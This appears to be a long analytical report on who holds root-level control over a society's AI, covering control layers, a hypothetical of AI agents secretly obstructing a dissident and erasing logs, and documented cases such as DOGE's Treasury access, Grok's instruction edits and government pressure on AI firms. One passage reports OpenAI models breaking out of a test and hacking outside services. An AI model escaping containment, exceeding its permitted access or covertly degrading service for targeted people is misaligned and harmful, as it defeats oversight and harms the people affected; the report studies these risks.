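People are "inside" a system if the holder of root-level access can take away their power to act. An official who can do nothing without a login is inside if the holder can cancel that login. A judge is outside as long as she can hear a case and send bailiffs without using the system. If the court moves all its work onto the system, she is inside, even though her legal powers haven't changed.

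### Six layers

A society's AI depends on several layers of technology, and a different person or organisation may control each one. One layer is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever holds them can run and retrain the model. Another layer consists of standing instructions, which a company or ministry gives the model before any user types anything, and permissions, which determine which files, accounts and tools the model may use.

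| Layer | Tests that full control would pass | What the holder could do to an ordinary person | Who outside could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Override and shut out, by switching services off | Cut off the AI that her clinic or employer relies on | Rival data centres; power suppliers; courts and police who can seize the building |
| Model weights and training | Change the rules | Train every copy to treat people like her as bad risks | Independent testers; users with another model to turn to |
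| A deployed model's standing instructions and permissions | Change the rules, override, shut out | Give her worse answers than other people get, without telling her | Users who compare answers; courts that can demand the instructions |
| Government payment, identity and record systems | All four | Stop her pension, cancel her identity card or take her name off a property register | Courts; auditors; banks and other bodies with separate records |
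| Weapons command | Change the rules, override, shut out | Detain, injure or kill her | Forces outside the command system; people who supply fuel and repairs; foreign states |
| Logs and audits | Alter the record | Erase the proof that anyone did any of this | Anyone with an independent copy; witnesses |

A company's market share is a poor guide to how much root-level access it has. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia can refuse to sell someone a chip, but a sale does not by itself let Nvidia decide what the buyer does with the chip. A cloud company, by contrast, can already switch off a customer's service.

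*Responsibility follows control* points out that the provider of a closed model usually keeps the weights private, controls customers' access and decides when to update the service. The provider's own staff may have more freedom in how they use the model than any customer. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends limiting who can use "helpful-only" models, even inside AI companies. These models follow any instruction.

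Changes to standing instructions are especially hard for users to notice, since someone who gets a poor answer usually can't tell whether the model is weak or was instructed to answer badly. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected, but they could object only because they had found out about it.

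Government payment systems give the most direct power over ordinary people, and they can be highly centralised. Most US federal bodies pay through a single Treasury bureau, according to *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Schneier says in *DOGE as a National Cyberattack* that the designers of the Treasury's systems followed the principle used for launching nuclear weapons, that no single person should have unlimited power.

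Being able to disable weapons is different from being able to command them. The blogger Curtis Yarvin has proposed small states under all-powerful chief executives, with a secret board whose cryptographic keys could disarm every government weapon. The board could lock the chief executive out of his own army. It would have root-level access only if it could also give the weapons orders, but anyone who could change the software that checks the keys might have that access.

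Control of the logs lets a holder use the other powers with less risk of being caught. The holder may not need to erase anything if nobody is keeping a log. The New York Times' *DOGE Put Critical Social Security Data at Risk, Whistle-Blower Says* (2025) reports a whistle-blower's allegation that DOGE members copied sensitive data to a server that lacked the usual independent monitoring.

### The AI stack as a constitution

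A written constitution settles who may make rules, who may overrule whom and who can be heard. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), Stanger argues that a few private firms are now settling these questions through the design of their "stack", the layers of hardware and software on which AI runs. The same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and can change the terms of access on its own. In Stanger's view, this makes the system authoritarian in structure, even if the people who run it mean well.

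"Owns" is too strong for some of these firms. Stanger also mentions that one leading AI company has committed to buying $250 billion of services from a single cloud provider, which shows that the provider has power over the AI company. They might restrain each other, but neither has to answer to the public.

Running AI at home would not necessarily solve the problem. Stanger describes a new chip from Nvidia and Microsoft that lets a home computer run a model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. But if the vendor writes the agent's permissions and can change them later, the vendor still controls the agent. The owner would have more control with an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, if she also set the permissions.

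Stanger wants AI systems to meet four conditions. Users would have to prove their identity to use dangerous capabilities, but not ordinary ones. Operators could prove what their machines were running without being able to read what users did on them. Local bodies such as public libraries would run their own small systems and connect them through open standards. People could take their history with an AI to another provider, much as they can keep a phone number when they change carriers. This last condition matters most to Stanger, who thinks it turns the others from good practice into rights.

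The proposal would make it harder to shut people out or change the rules for everyone at once. But whoever issued the proofs of identity could shut out a critic by refusing to issue one. Stanger also exaggerates in writing that people inside these systems have "no exit and no voice". Customers can already switch between AI companies, although they may lose months of accumulated context.

The essay is more convincing about checks that a company creates for itself. Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts, and provided more than $200 million for it. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. The board was inside the system because the company had decided what the board could review.

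### How to silence one citizen

No country yet runs its public services entirely on AI agents. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier (2025) did not expect AI to fully govern people soon, but observed that governments already use it to govern.

Imagine a country where AI agents from one supplier handle benefits, permits, bank payments and court filings. The interior minister and the supplier's chief executive form the controlling group. Ana, a baker with two children, has published documents showing that the minister hid contamination in her town's water. Arresting her would draw attention to the documents, so the two decide to wear her down.

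1. The chief executive adds a line to the agents' standing instructions. They are to treat Ana as a high fraud risk and give routine reasons for every decision about her. In the past the minister would have needed a memo. A secretary would have read it, and a ministry lawyer might have asked what law allowed it.
2. Ana's child benefit stops, pending a review. A caseworker who knew the family would have noticed that nothing about their situation had changed.
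3. Her bakery's permit is due for renewal. The permit agent asks for a new inspection but never finds a free date. The inspector who came last year could have told his office that the kitchen was clean.
4. The bank's agent blocks her payment to the flour mill. A bank clerk would have recognised a payment that Ana makes every month.
5. Ana files a complaint in court. The filing agent returns it three times because of small mistakes in the form, so no judge sees it. A court clerk could have accepted it at the counter and given her a stamped receipt.
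6. A reporter starts asking questions. The chief executive deletes the instruction and the log entry that shows who wrote it, leaving four dull decisions by four different offices. An auditor who had an earlier copy of the log would have seen what was missing.

Seven people could once have refused or noticed. In the automated version none of them is there.

However, human officials have often gone along with this sort of thing. From the 1970s, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, secretly wrecked dissidents' careers and friendships, which it called *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"). This took a great deal of work, whereas Ana's enemies need to write only one line of text. By 1989, the Stasi had about 90,000 full-time employees as well as its informers.

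Doing the same to many people would still be risky. Suppose each target has a 1% chance of exposing the scheme, perhaps by comparing experiences with another victim. The group could silence Ana fairly safely, but with 300 targets the chance of exposure would be about 95%, if each target's chance is independent of the others. Secret persecution therefore works better against a few troublesome people than against a whole movement.

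Ana can still sell bread for cash and tell her customers what is happening, and a lawyer could take her complaint to a judge's office on paper. The judge could order the supplier to restore her payments and send police if it refused. That would work only if the judge and the police could act without the supplier's agents. If the court had used another company's software, her complaint might have reached a judge at the first attempt.

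### Where the comparison with a computer breaks down

A traditional Unix machine has one root account, but a society can divide the same powers among many holders. Some computer designers have done this too. Plan 9, an experimental successor to Unix, has no superuser. The widely used Linux system splits root's power into separate permissions (its manual lists 41), so that an attacker who hijacks one program can do less damage. But programmers have attached so many tasks to one of these permissions that, according to the manual, it can plausibly be called "the new root". Power divided among institutions can become concentrated again in the same way. For example, a country might give five agencies separate powers over its AI and then, for convenience, let one contractor administer all five.

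Physical force can also defeat software. Police could arrest a chief executive to stop them issuing commands, and data centres need electricity. The largest data centre in Frankfurt, which Hoof visited, keeps 480,000 litres of diesel on site, enough to run its backup generators for 48 hours. After that it would depend on deliveries from an oil refinery. Anyone able to block the roads could eventually shut it down, unless the controlling group had enough willing soldiers or obedient weapons to reopen them. Command of weapons matters most because whoever holds it could defend the other layers.

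An ordinary program carries out whatever command the root user gives it, even a mistyped one that wipes the disk. An AI agent has to interpret its instructions. If ordered to obstruct Ana, it might refuse, apply the order to another woman with the same name, or reveal the order to a caseworker who asked. The chief executive could try to train this behaviour out of the model, but he might not know whether he had succeeded until an agent exposed him.

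He might also not understand the system well enough to get what he wanted from it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. To have it, someone must be able to:

- set goals and change them;
- find out what is happening, decide what to do and act on it, over and over;
- cope with whatever gets in the way;
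- keep the parts of the system working towards the same ends.

Root-level access mainly provides the power to act. A minister who has it must still work out which of 40 million files matter and whether the reports on his screen are true. According to Hoof, even DOGE's AI tools struggled with government databases written in COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s, because the tools had been trained mostly on newer languages. More capable AI could explain such systems to the minister, but he would have to trust its explanations.

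Ordinary people get little protection if the person with root-level access doesn't understand the system, because breaking a system takes much less understanding than running it. Someone who didn't know how to run a pension system could still stop the pensions. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *“DOGE” Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks* lists accidental delays in payments to millions of people, including retirees and veterans, among the risks.

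## Who holds this kind of access today, and what has limited its use?

As of late 2026, nobody has root-level access to a whole society's AI. Several governments and companies have had partial access of this kind to systems that many people rely on. Court records, official statements and company documents show how they used it and who limited that use.

### The Treasury's payment systems

In January 2025, two members of DOGE, Marko Elez and Thomas Krause, started work on the systems through which the US Treasury makes about 88% of federal payments, worth $5.46 trillion a year. Elez was an engineer who had worked for Elon Musk's companies. Krause kept his job running a software firm. The federal judge Jeannette Vargas (2025) described their access in *New York v. Trump*. Elez had a monitored laptop, permission to read payment data, and copies of the systems' source code, which he could edit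 only in a separate test environment. Krause had no account of his own, but he could watch staff use theirs.

An administrator also mistakenly gave Elez the power to change data in one payment system. GAO found that he had this power for about a day. Elez changed nothing, and officials do not think he knew he could.

The team's tasks included finding payments that might conflict with President Trump's order to pause foreign aid. It first planned to intercept payments from USAID, the foreign-aid agency, but the State Department took over that check, and the team's work interrupted no USAID payments. Elez then helped automate a search for four other types of payment. The search flagged four files on 7 February, which the State Department cleared the same day, and another on 10 February, which the State Department asked the Treasury not to process. This work required only ordinary software.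 The states that sued had also alleged that DOGE might be feeding payment data into an outside AI system, but Vargas noted that the government had produced evidence against this.

The Treasury had told Congress that the DOGE team only wanted to review the integrity of the payments. But two unnamed sources told the Associated Press that the purpose was to stop money reaching USAID (Hussein, 2025, *DOGE was given the job of stopping Treasury payments to USAID*).

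David Lebryk, the career official in charge of payments, was briefly running the whole Treasury when its chief of staff told senior officials on 24 January to give DOGE access so that it could freeze USAID payments. Lebryk replied that he did not believe the Treasury had the legal authority to stop a payment that an agency had certified, according to a timeline in *Agency Breakdown Treasury Department* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. In an NPR interview published in Michigan Public's *Federal employee of the year awarded to retired Treasury Department official* (2025), Lebryk called the request unwise and illegal. He said that nobody fired him but that it was clear he needed to go. The Treasury says he mischaracterises what happened.

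Elez received the source code four days after the chief of staff's email. On 13 February, Krause took over the duties of Lebryk's old post.

Judges had more effect. Nineteen states sued on 7 February, and a court cut off the DOGE team's access the next day. On 21 February, Judge Vargas replaced that emergency order with an injunction, after finding that the Treasury had brought the team in hastily and without proper training. But Vargas refused to stop the team from building tools to halt payments, because the states had shown harm only from the exposure of their bank details. By 27 May the Treasury had trained and vetted five DOGE members to the court's satisfaction. Vargas allowed them access and let the Treasury admit others on the same conditions without asking the court each time.

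The injunction therefore controlled who could see the data but not what the government could do with the payments. According to the states' brief in the case, *Brief for State Appellees* (Underwood, Murdukhayeva and colleagues, 2026), DOGE seems to have broken up by November 2025, although one of its spokespeople denied this. In a separate case, an appeals court lifted the limits on DOGE's access to Social Security data in April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal*, 2026).

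Much later, in April 2026, GAO reported that the payments bureau had fully applied only five of the 14 security controls GAO checked. The bureau could not list the systems Krause had seen, because viewing a system over someone's shoulder is not logged under the viewer's name. One DOGE employee had also emailed unencrypted payment information, which may have exposed the personal data of more than 350 people, according to the *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026). The department's inspector general was less critical, concluding in June that the controls were "generally adequate" but had weaknesses (Treasury OIG's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate but Weaknesses and Deficiencies Exist* (2026)).

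### Could AI let a president do without the staff?

Lebryk could at least make the request awkward, and someone had to replace him. In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) call the number and continuity of civil servants a "ballast" that resists sudden change. They argue that if AI did the civil servants' work, a president could redirect a welfare programme or an immigration agency by changing one instruction.

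Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, has developed this idea furthest, in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). The paper starts from a theory now popular at the Supreme Court, that all executive power belongs to the president personally. Lawyers have argued for two centuries about whether the president may therefore fire any official. Rozenshtein thinks a practical obstacle to presidential control has always mattered more. One person cannot direct nearly three million employees, who may stall, misread their instructions or not know what the president wants.

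AI could remove that obstacle in stages. The government would first use it to read employees' messages and reports. It would then train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and run every memo and recommendation past it. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues, but the model could supply a presidential opinion on wetland permits or the labelling of organic food. Aides would occasionally show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the model. In the full lecture, which the legal research group LawAI republished, Rozenshtein says that DOGE has already used Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, so its developer, Meta, had no way to refuse.

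Rozenshtein describes four other ways AI could enlarge presidential power: longer emergencies, enforcement of every minor violation, floods of government messaging, and military decisions too fast and secret for Congress to review. A president who controlled the staff could use each of these powers across every agency at once, which would strengthen all four.

According to Rozenshtein, today's tools are enough for all this, but the government's own inventory suggests that it is still far from using them that way. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the rise over the previous year at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known are pilots or at an earlier stage, and many of the rest do routine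 office work. Agencies classify 445 as "high-impact", meaning that AI can be the main basis for a decision that seriously affects someone. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of these and the Justice Department 114, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*.

One entry does resemble Rozenshtein's proxy. The health department hired the software company Palantir to scan grant applications and flag those that conflict with the administration's policies. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, consider this more a problem with the policy than with the AI, since agencies are supposed to follow executive orders. That is fair but incomplete, because a human reviewer who thought an order unlawful could have approved a doubtful application or asked a lawyer. Rozenshtein worries about losing thousands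 of such small decisions.

Agencies must test high-impact AI systems, assess their effects, monitor them and offer a way to appeal. But Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about these measures. FedScoop reported that some agencies dropped the "high-impact" label around the deadline for meeting the requirements. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from submitting an inventory of their AI uses, and DOGE's own uses do not appear in the inventory.

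For now, a president who wanted to command the government through AI would be hindered mainly by the fact that dozens of agencies use different systems. Contractors helped build 72% of the systems in operation whose origin is known. No single written instruction controls them all. Merging them onto one platform would make Rozenshtein's scenario much easier to carry out.

The proxy might also be secretly loyal to whoever trained it, and that person could choose which of its decisions the president saw. DiNapoli (2026), replying to Rozenshtein, warns that a system run from the Oval Office could also reshape government records. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to reach the federal workforce eventually, whoever is president.

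### Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI, publicly answers users on the social network X. xAI staff can edit its standing instructions, and three edits caused trouble in 2025.

In February, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process, and promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review. It did not name the person responsible.

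In July, xAI officially instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Users, journalists and Jewish organisations protested, and a Turkish court ordered some of its posts blocked. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised, blaming an update to the bot's code that had been live for 16 hours.

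Outsiders caught all three changes quickly because Grok answers everyone in the same place, so thousands of people could see the same strange replies and compare them. By July they could also read the new instruction, because xAI had kept its promise to publish Grok's instructions. Publishing them would have helped less if the company had trained the bias into the model's weights. In each case xAI, which had made the mistake or let it happen, also decided what to fix and what to disclose.

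### OpenAI's halt order

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then suspended some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. On 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

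OpenAI's November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a useful safeguard against AI that escapes its developers, but it offers no protection against the developers themselves, because OpenAI decides when to give and lift the order.

Outside pressure on that decision is weak. OpenAI's published policy says it will halt development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of risk, and after the July incident some safety experts thought a model might have reached that level (Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026)). EU law requires leading developers to have a policy of this kind, but the promise to halt is voluntary. The company has since agreed to hire an outside auditor under the White House accord of September 2026.

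### Anthropic and the US government

Anthropic had a different kind of control over the US military's AI. The Defense Department was using Anthropic's Claude models, reportedly including in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The company's terms prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate.

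In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to drop the limits. Dario Amodei refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can keep a supplier out of military contractors' work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, saying it contained similar limits.

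Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures because they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under another law. So the government could punish Anthropic for refusing but did not make it change the terms. If Anthropic withheld its models, the department could still buy from other companies.

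This dispute is the clearest case of a company limiting what a government does with AI. Such a limit is fragile, because Amodei refused based on his own and his colleagues' judgement, and a different chief executive could have signed.

On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using export-control powers better known for restricting chip sales. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, the newly released Claude Fable 5, but American customers lost access to it too.

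The reason for the order is disputed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes it to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was not seriously alarmed and was continuing its feud with Anthropic. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected to how this one had done so. The models became available again on 1 July.

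At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of American companies. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary" framework for such cases but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also describes the system as de facto licensing. A company that cannot read the rules has trouble arguing in court that officials broke them and has good reason to stay on friendly terms with those officials.

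### Starlink over Ukraine

Ukraine's army depends heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service that Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs. SpaceX decides where the service works. In September 2022, Ukrainian officials asked for coverage as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet there. Musk refused, and wrote a year later that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut existing coverage during a Ukrainian offensive that autumn, leaving some troops without communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

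A senior adviser to Ukraine's president, Mykhailo Podolyak, said the refusal over Crimea had led to civilian deaths, because the surviving ships went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. But Ukraine kept using Starlink because it had no other service as good. In 2023 the Pentagon began buying Starlink service for Ukraine under contract, so SpaceX was now dealing with a much more important customer than Ukraine. In February 2026 SpaceX used the same kind of control in Ukraine's favour. It limited service there to registered terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using it.

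### A prosecutor's email

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies risk penalties if they provide services to a person under sanctions. The court, which sits in The Hague, used Microsoft's email.

The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. A spokesperson said Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The two statements are compatible, since Khan could lose his service while the court kept its own, but they don't make clear whether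 Microsoft or the court disconnected him.

European politicians objected that Washington could use a software supplier to interfere with the International Criminal Court, which sits in Europe. Microsoft had promised in April to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. By October, the International Criminal Court was nevertheless planning to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German package, according to the German newspaper Handelsblatt.

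### Who passes the four tests?

The table shows how each holder fares on the four tests of root-level access, based only on what is documented or what control of the system clearly allows.

| Holder and system | Change the rules? | Override others? | Shut people out? | Alter the record? | What limited the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE team, Treasury payments | Only in a test copy | Could flag payments, but the State Department decided | No | For about a day, by mistake | Technical limits; courts |
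| xAI, Grok | Yes | Yes | Yes | Could delete posts, but not other people's copies | Users; press |
| OpenAI, its own models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not known | Mainly its own policy |
| US government, Anthropic's models | No | Yes, by forcing a withdrawal | Yes | No sign of it | Anthropic's refusal; a court, in part |
| SpaceX, Starlink | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not known | Large government customers |
| US government through Microsoft, Khan's email | No sign of it | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | A rival provider |

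The companies come closest to passing all four tests, but each only within its own product. xAI could rewrite Grok completely, but it had no power over a newspaper that printed Grok's answers. The US government passes fewer tests but has a much wider reach, because it can give orders to the companies. If a government and its main AI supplier acted together, the government's legal power and the supplier's technical access would make up for most of what each lacks alone. Anthropic's refusal mattered because the company and the government disagreed instead of acting together.

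Courts were the only check that made the US government change course against its will. They can move fast, as the emergency order in the Treasury case shows, but judges ruled only on the complaint before them. Nineteen states won better training and vetting for the people who handled their bank details, but they got no ruling on whether those people could block payments.

Lebryk's open refusal achieved less than the routine precautions of the people who ran the systems. They confined Elez's edits to a test environment, so he could not have altered a live payment even if ordered to. But he was also accidentally given wider access, which shows how easily such a precaution can fail.

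Customers could leave a provider more easily when a rival offered a substitute. Proton gave Khan a new email address, and OpenAI gave the Defense Department an alternative to Anthropic. Ukraine had no comparable alternative to SpaceX, so its complaints had little effect until a richer customer became involved.

Users and journalists were most effective against Grok, whose faults anyone could see. They would have far more trouble with an agent that decides benefit claims in private, because each applicant sees only one decision. Even the Treasury, which had its own logs and more than a year to look, could not tell auditors everything Krause had seen.

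## Could people still leave?

People who are unhappy with a ruler or a company can move to another country, move their money, change supplier or do without. Leaving may make them better off, but it restrains the powerful only if the powerful lose something by it. In much of precolonial Southeast Asia, land was plentiful and people were scarce, so peasants who fled to the hills deprived their king of taxes and soldiers. A ruler with enough machines to replace them might lose little if they left.

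### Moving to another country

A threat to emigrate is credible if another country will admit the emigrant and her own will let her leave. Countries have often admitted foreigners because employers needed workers. West Germany began recruiting foreign "guest workers" in 1955, when its factories were short of staff, and stopped in 1973 as an oil crisis hit the economy. By then millions had settled, and German courts protected many of them from removal even after the country stopped recruiting newcomers.

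Cheap machine labour would weaken this reason to admit people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a migrant pays 12,000 a year in tax and uses public services worth 9,000, so her new country gains 3,000. If she can't find paid work, she costs it 9,000. Automation might cut the cost of her services to 1,000. A rich country could easily afford that, but it would still gain nothing by admitting her. Nurses and builders may stay welcome longer than programmers, because robots lag behind software.

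Governments also admit people for other reasons. Relatives of citizens and residents get most American green cards, and the European Union took in more than four million people who fled Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Several countries sell residence to rich investors. People who have only their work to offer have the most to lose.

Computers already help governments control who leaves. Saudi Arabia's Absher app let men give or withdraw permission for their wives and daughters to travel abroad, until a 2019 reform ended that requirement for women over 21. Automatic face and identity checks could enforce such rules at every border crossing with few staff. They would also replace officers like Harald Jäger, the East German who opened his Berlin crossing to a growing crowd on 9 November 1989 without orders.

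East Germany built its wall to keep workers it needed. A controlling group that needed few workers could close its borders more easily but would have less reason to, except perhaps to keep chip engineers and people who knew its secrets. It might be glad to see its critics go. Cuba let about 125,000 people leave through the port of Mariel in 1980, which rid Fidel Castro's government of many opponents.

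### Moving money

Withdrawing money puts pressure on banks, which lend out deposits, and on governments, which tax the wealth that stays. When Greeks rushed to withdraw their savings in 2015, the government shut the banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Controls like these hurt almost everyone, which discourages governments from using them. AI that screened every payment could instead block one family's transfer and let all the others through.

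Chinese officials did something similar with simple software in 2022. Customers who could not get their savings out of several rural banks were travelling to the city of Zhengzhou to protest. Officials turned the Covid health codes on 1,317 people's phones red, which restricted their movements. The public found out, and the city punished five officials.

Much of the wealth in AI is harder to move than the merchants' money that Montesquieu had in mind. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, will have cost $58 billion when complete, and its owner cannot move it abroad. A government that answered to voters could therefore tax it, though the owner might build the next one elsewhere. Small savers have less leverage over the owner, because a controlling group would not need their deposits if income from existing machines paid for new ones.

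### Changing supplier

A customer who dislikes one AI company can switch to another, but a government can give orders to both. Open-weight models offer a more secure exit, because nobody can take back a file people have already downloaded. Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, make most of the strongest open-weight models. OpenAI and Google have released smaller ones.

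Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of ability. The lag in cyber skills was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A British government institute had estimated it at four to seven months, Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. AI companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the public is further behind a controlling group than these figures suggest.

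Open models are nevertheless good enough for a lot of paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. But Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could also turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Findings like this give governments a reason to restrict open models.

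Free weights are also expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its file is 1.56 terabytes according to Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing power. That is about 100 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. The computer needs the whole file in fast memory, even though it uses only a small part of the model at each step. One machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips can run the model, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the chip-rental firm Vast.ai. Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving many users.

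Sharing such a machine is much cheaper than buying one, because a household would leave it idle most of the day, while a data centre can spread the cost over thousands of customers. Thunder Compute lists online access to Kimi K3 at $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $15 per million that it writes. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) notes that large businesses that want to run the model themselves need a commercial licence from Moonshot.

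Most people who switch to an open model will rent it, often from companies they already depend on. In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting its Kimi K3 model and wanted up to 30% of the revenue, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). If Microsoft agreed, a customer who left OpenAI for Kimi K3 could still be relying on Microsoft's computers, which supply much of OpenAI's computing power.

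### Who owns the computers?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Customers can still rent capacity, because the leading AI developers probably used less than half of the total, but there are few large owners to rent it from.

The biggest data centers keep growing because training a large model splits the work among many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The chips work best close together, with an enormous supply of electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene had 824. The city of San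 Diego uses about 800 on average. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

China has a severe shortage of computing capacity. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even the leading makers of open models therefore depend on foreign chips.

### The chip rule of November 2026

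In July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand for Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). The United States bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could use them over the internet in data centres abroad. In early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

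A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this practice worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas operators must also identify the end users. The same rule abolishes an unenforced control on exporting some model weights, so Washington is relying more heavily on controlling chips, which are much harder to copy than weights.

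Moonshot expects the time between its major model releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is already late, which one source blamed partly on American companies' defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). If open models are partly trained on closed models' answers, the makers of closed models can slow the development of alternatives to their products.

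These are forecasts, made when the rule was a week old, and scarcity may also encourage efficiency. Z.ai says its new GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models about three to four times its size. The rule doesn't affect models people have already downloaded, but users who rely on them need someone to keep making better models.

### Countries without frontier AI

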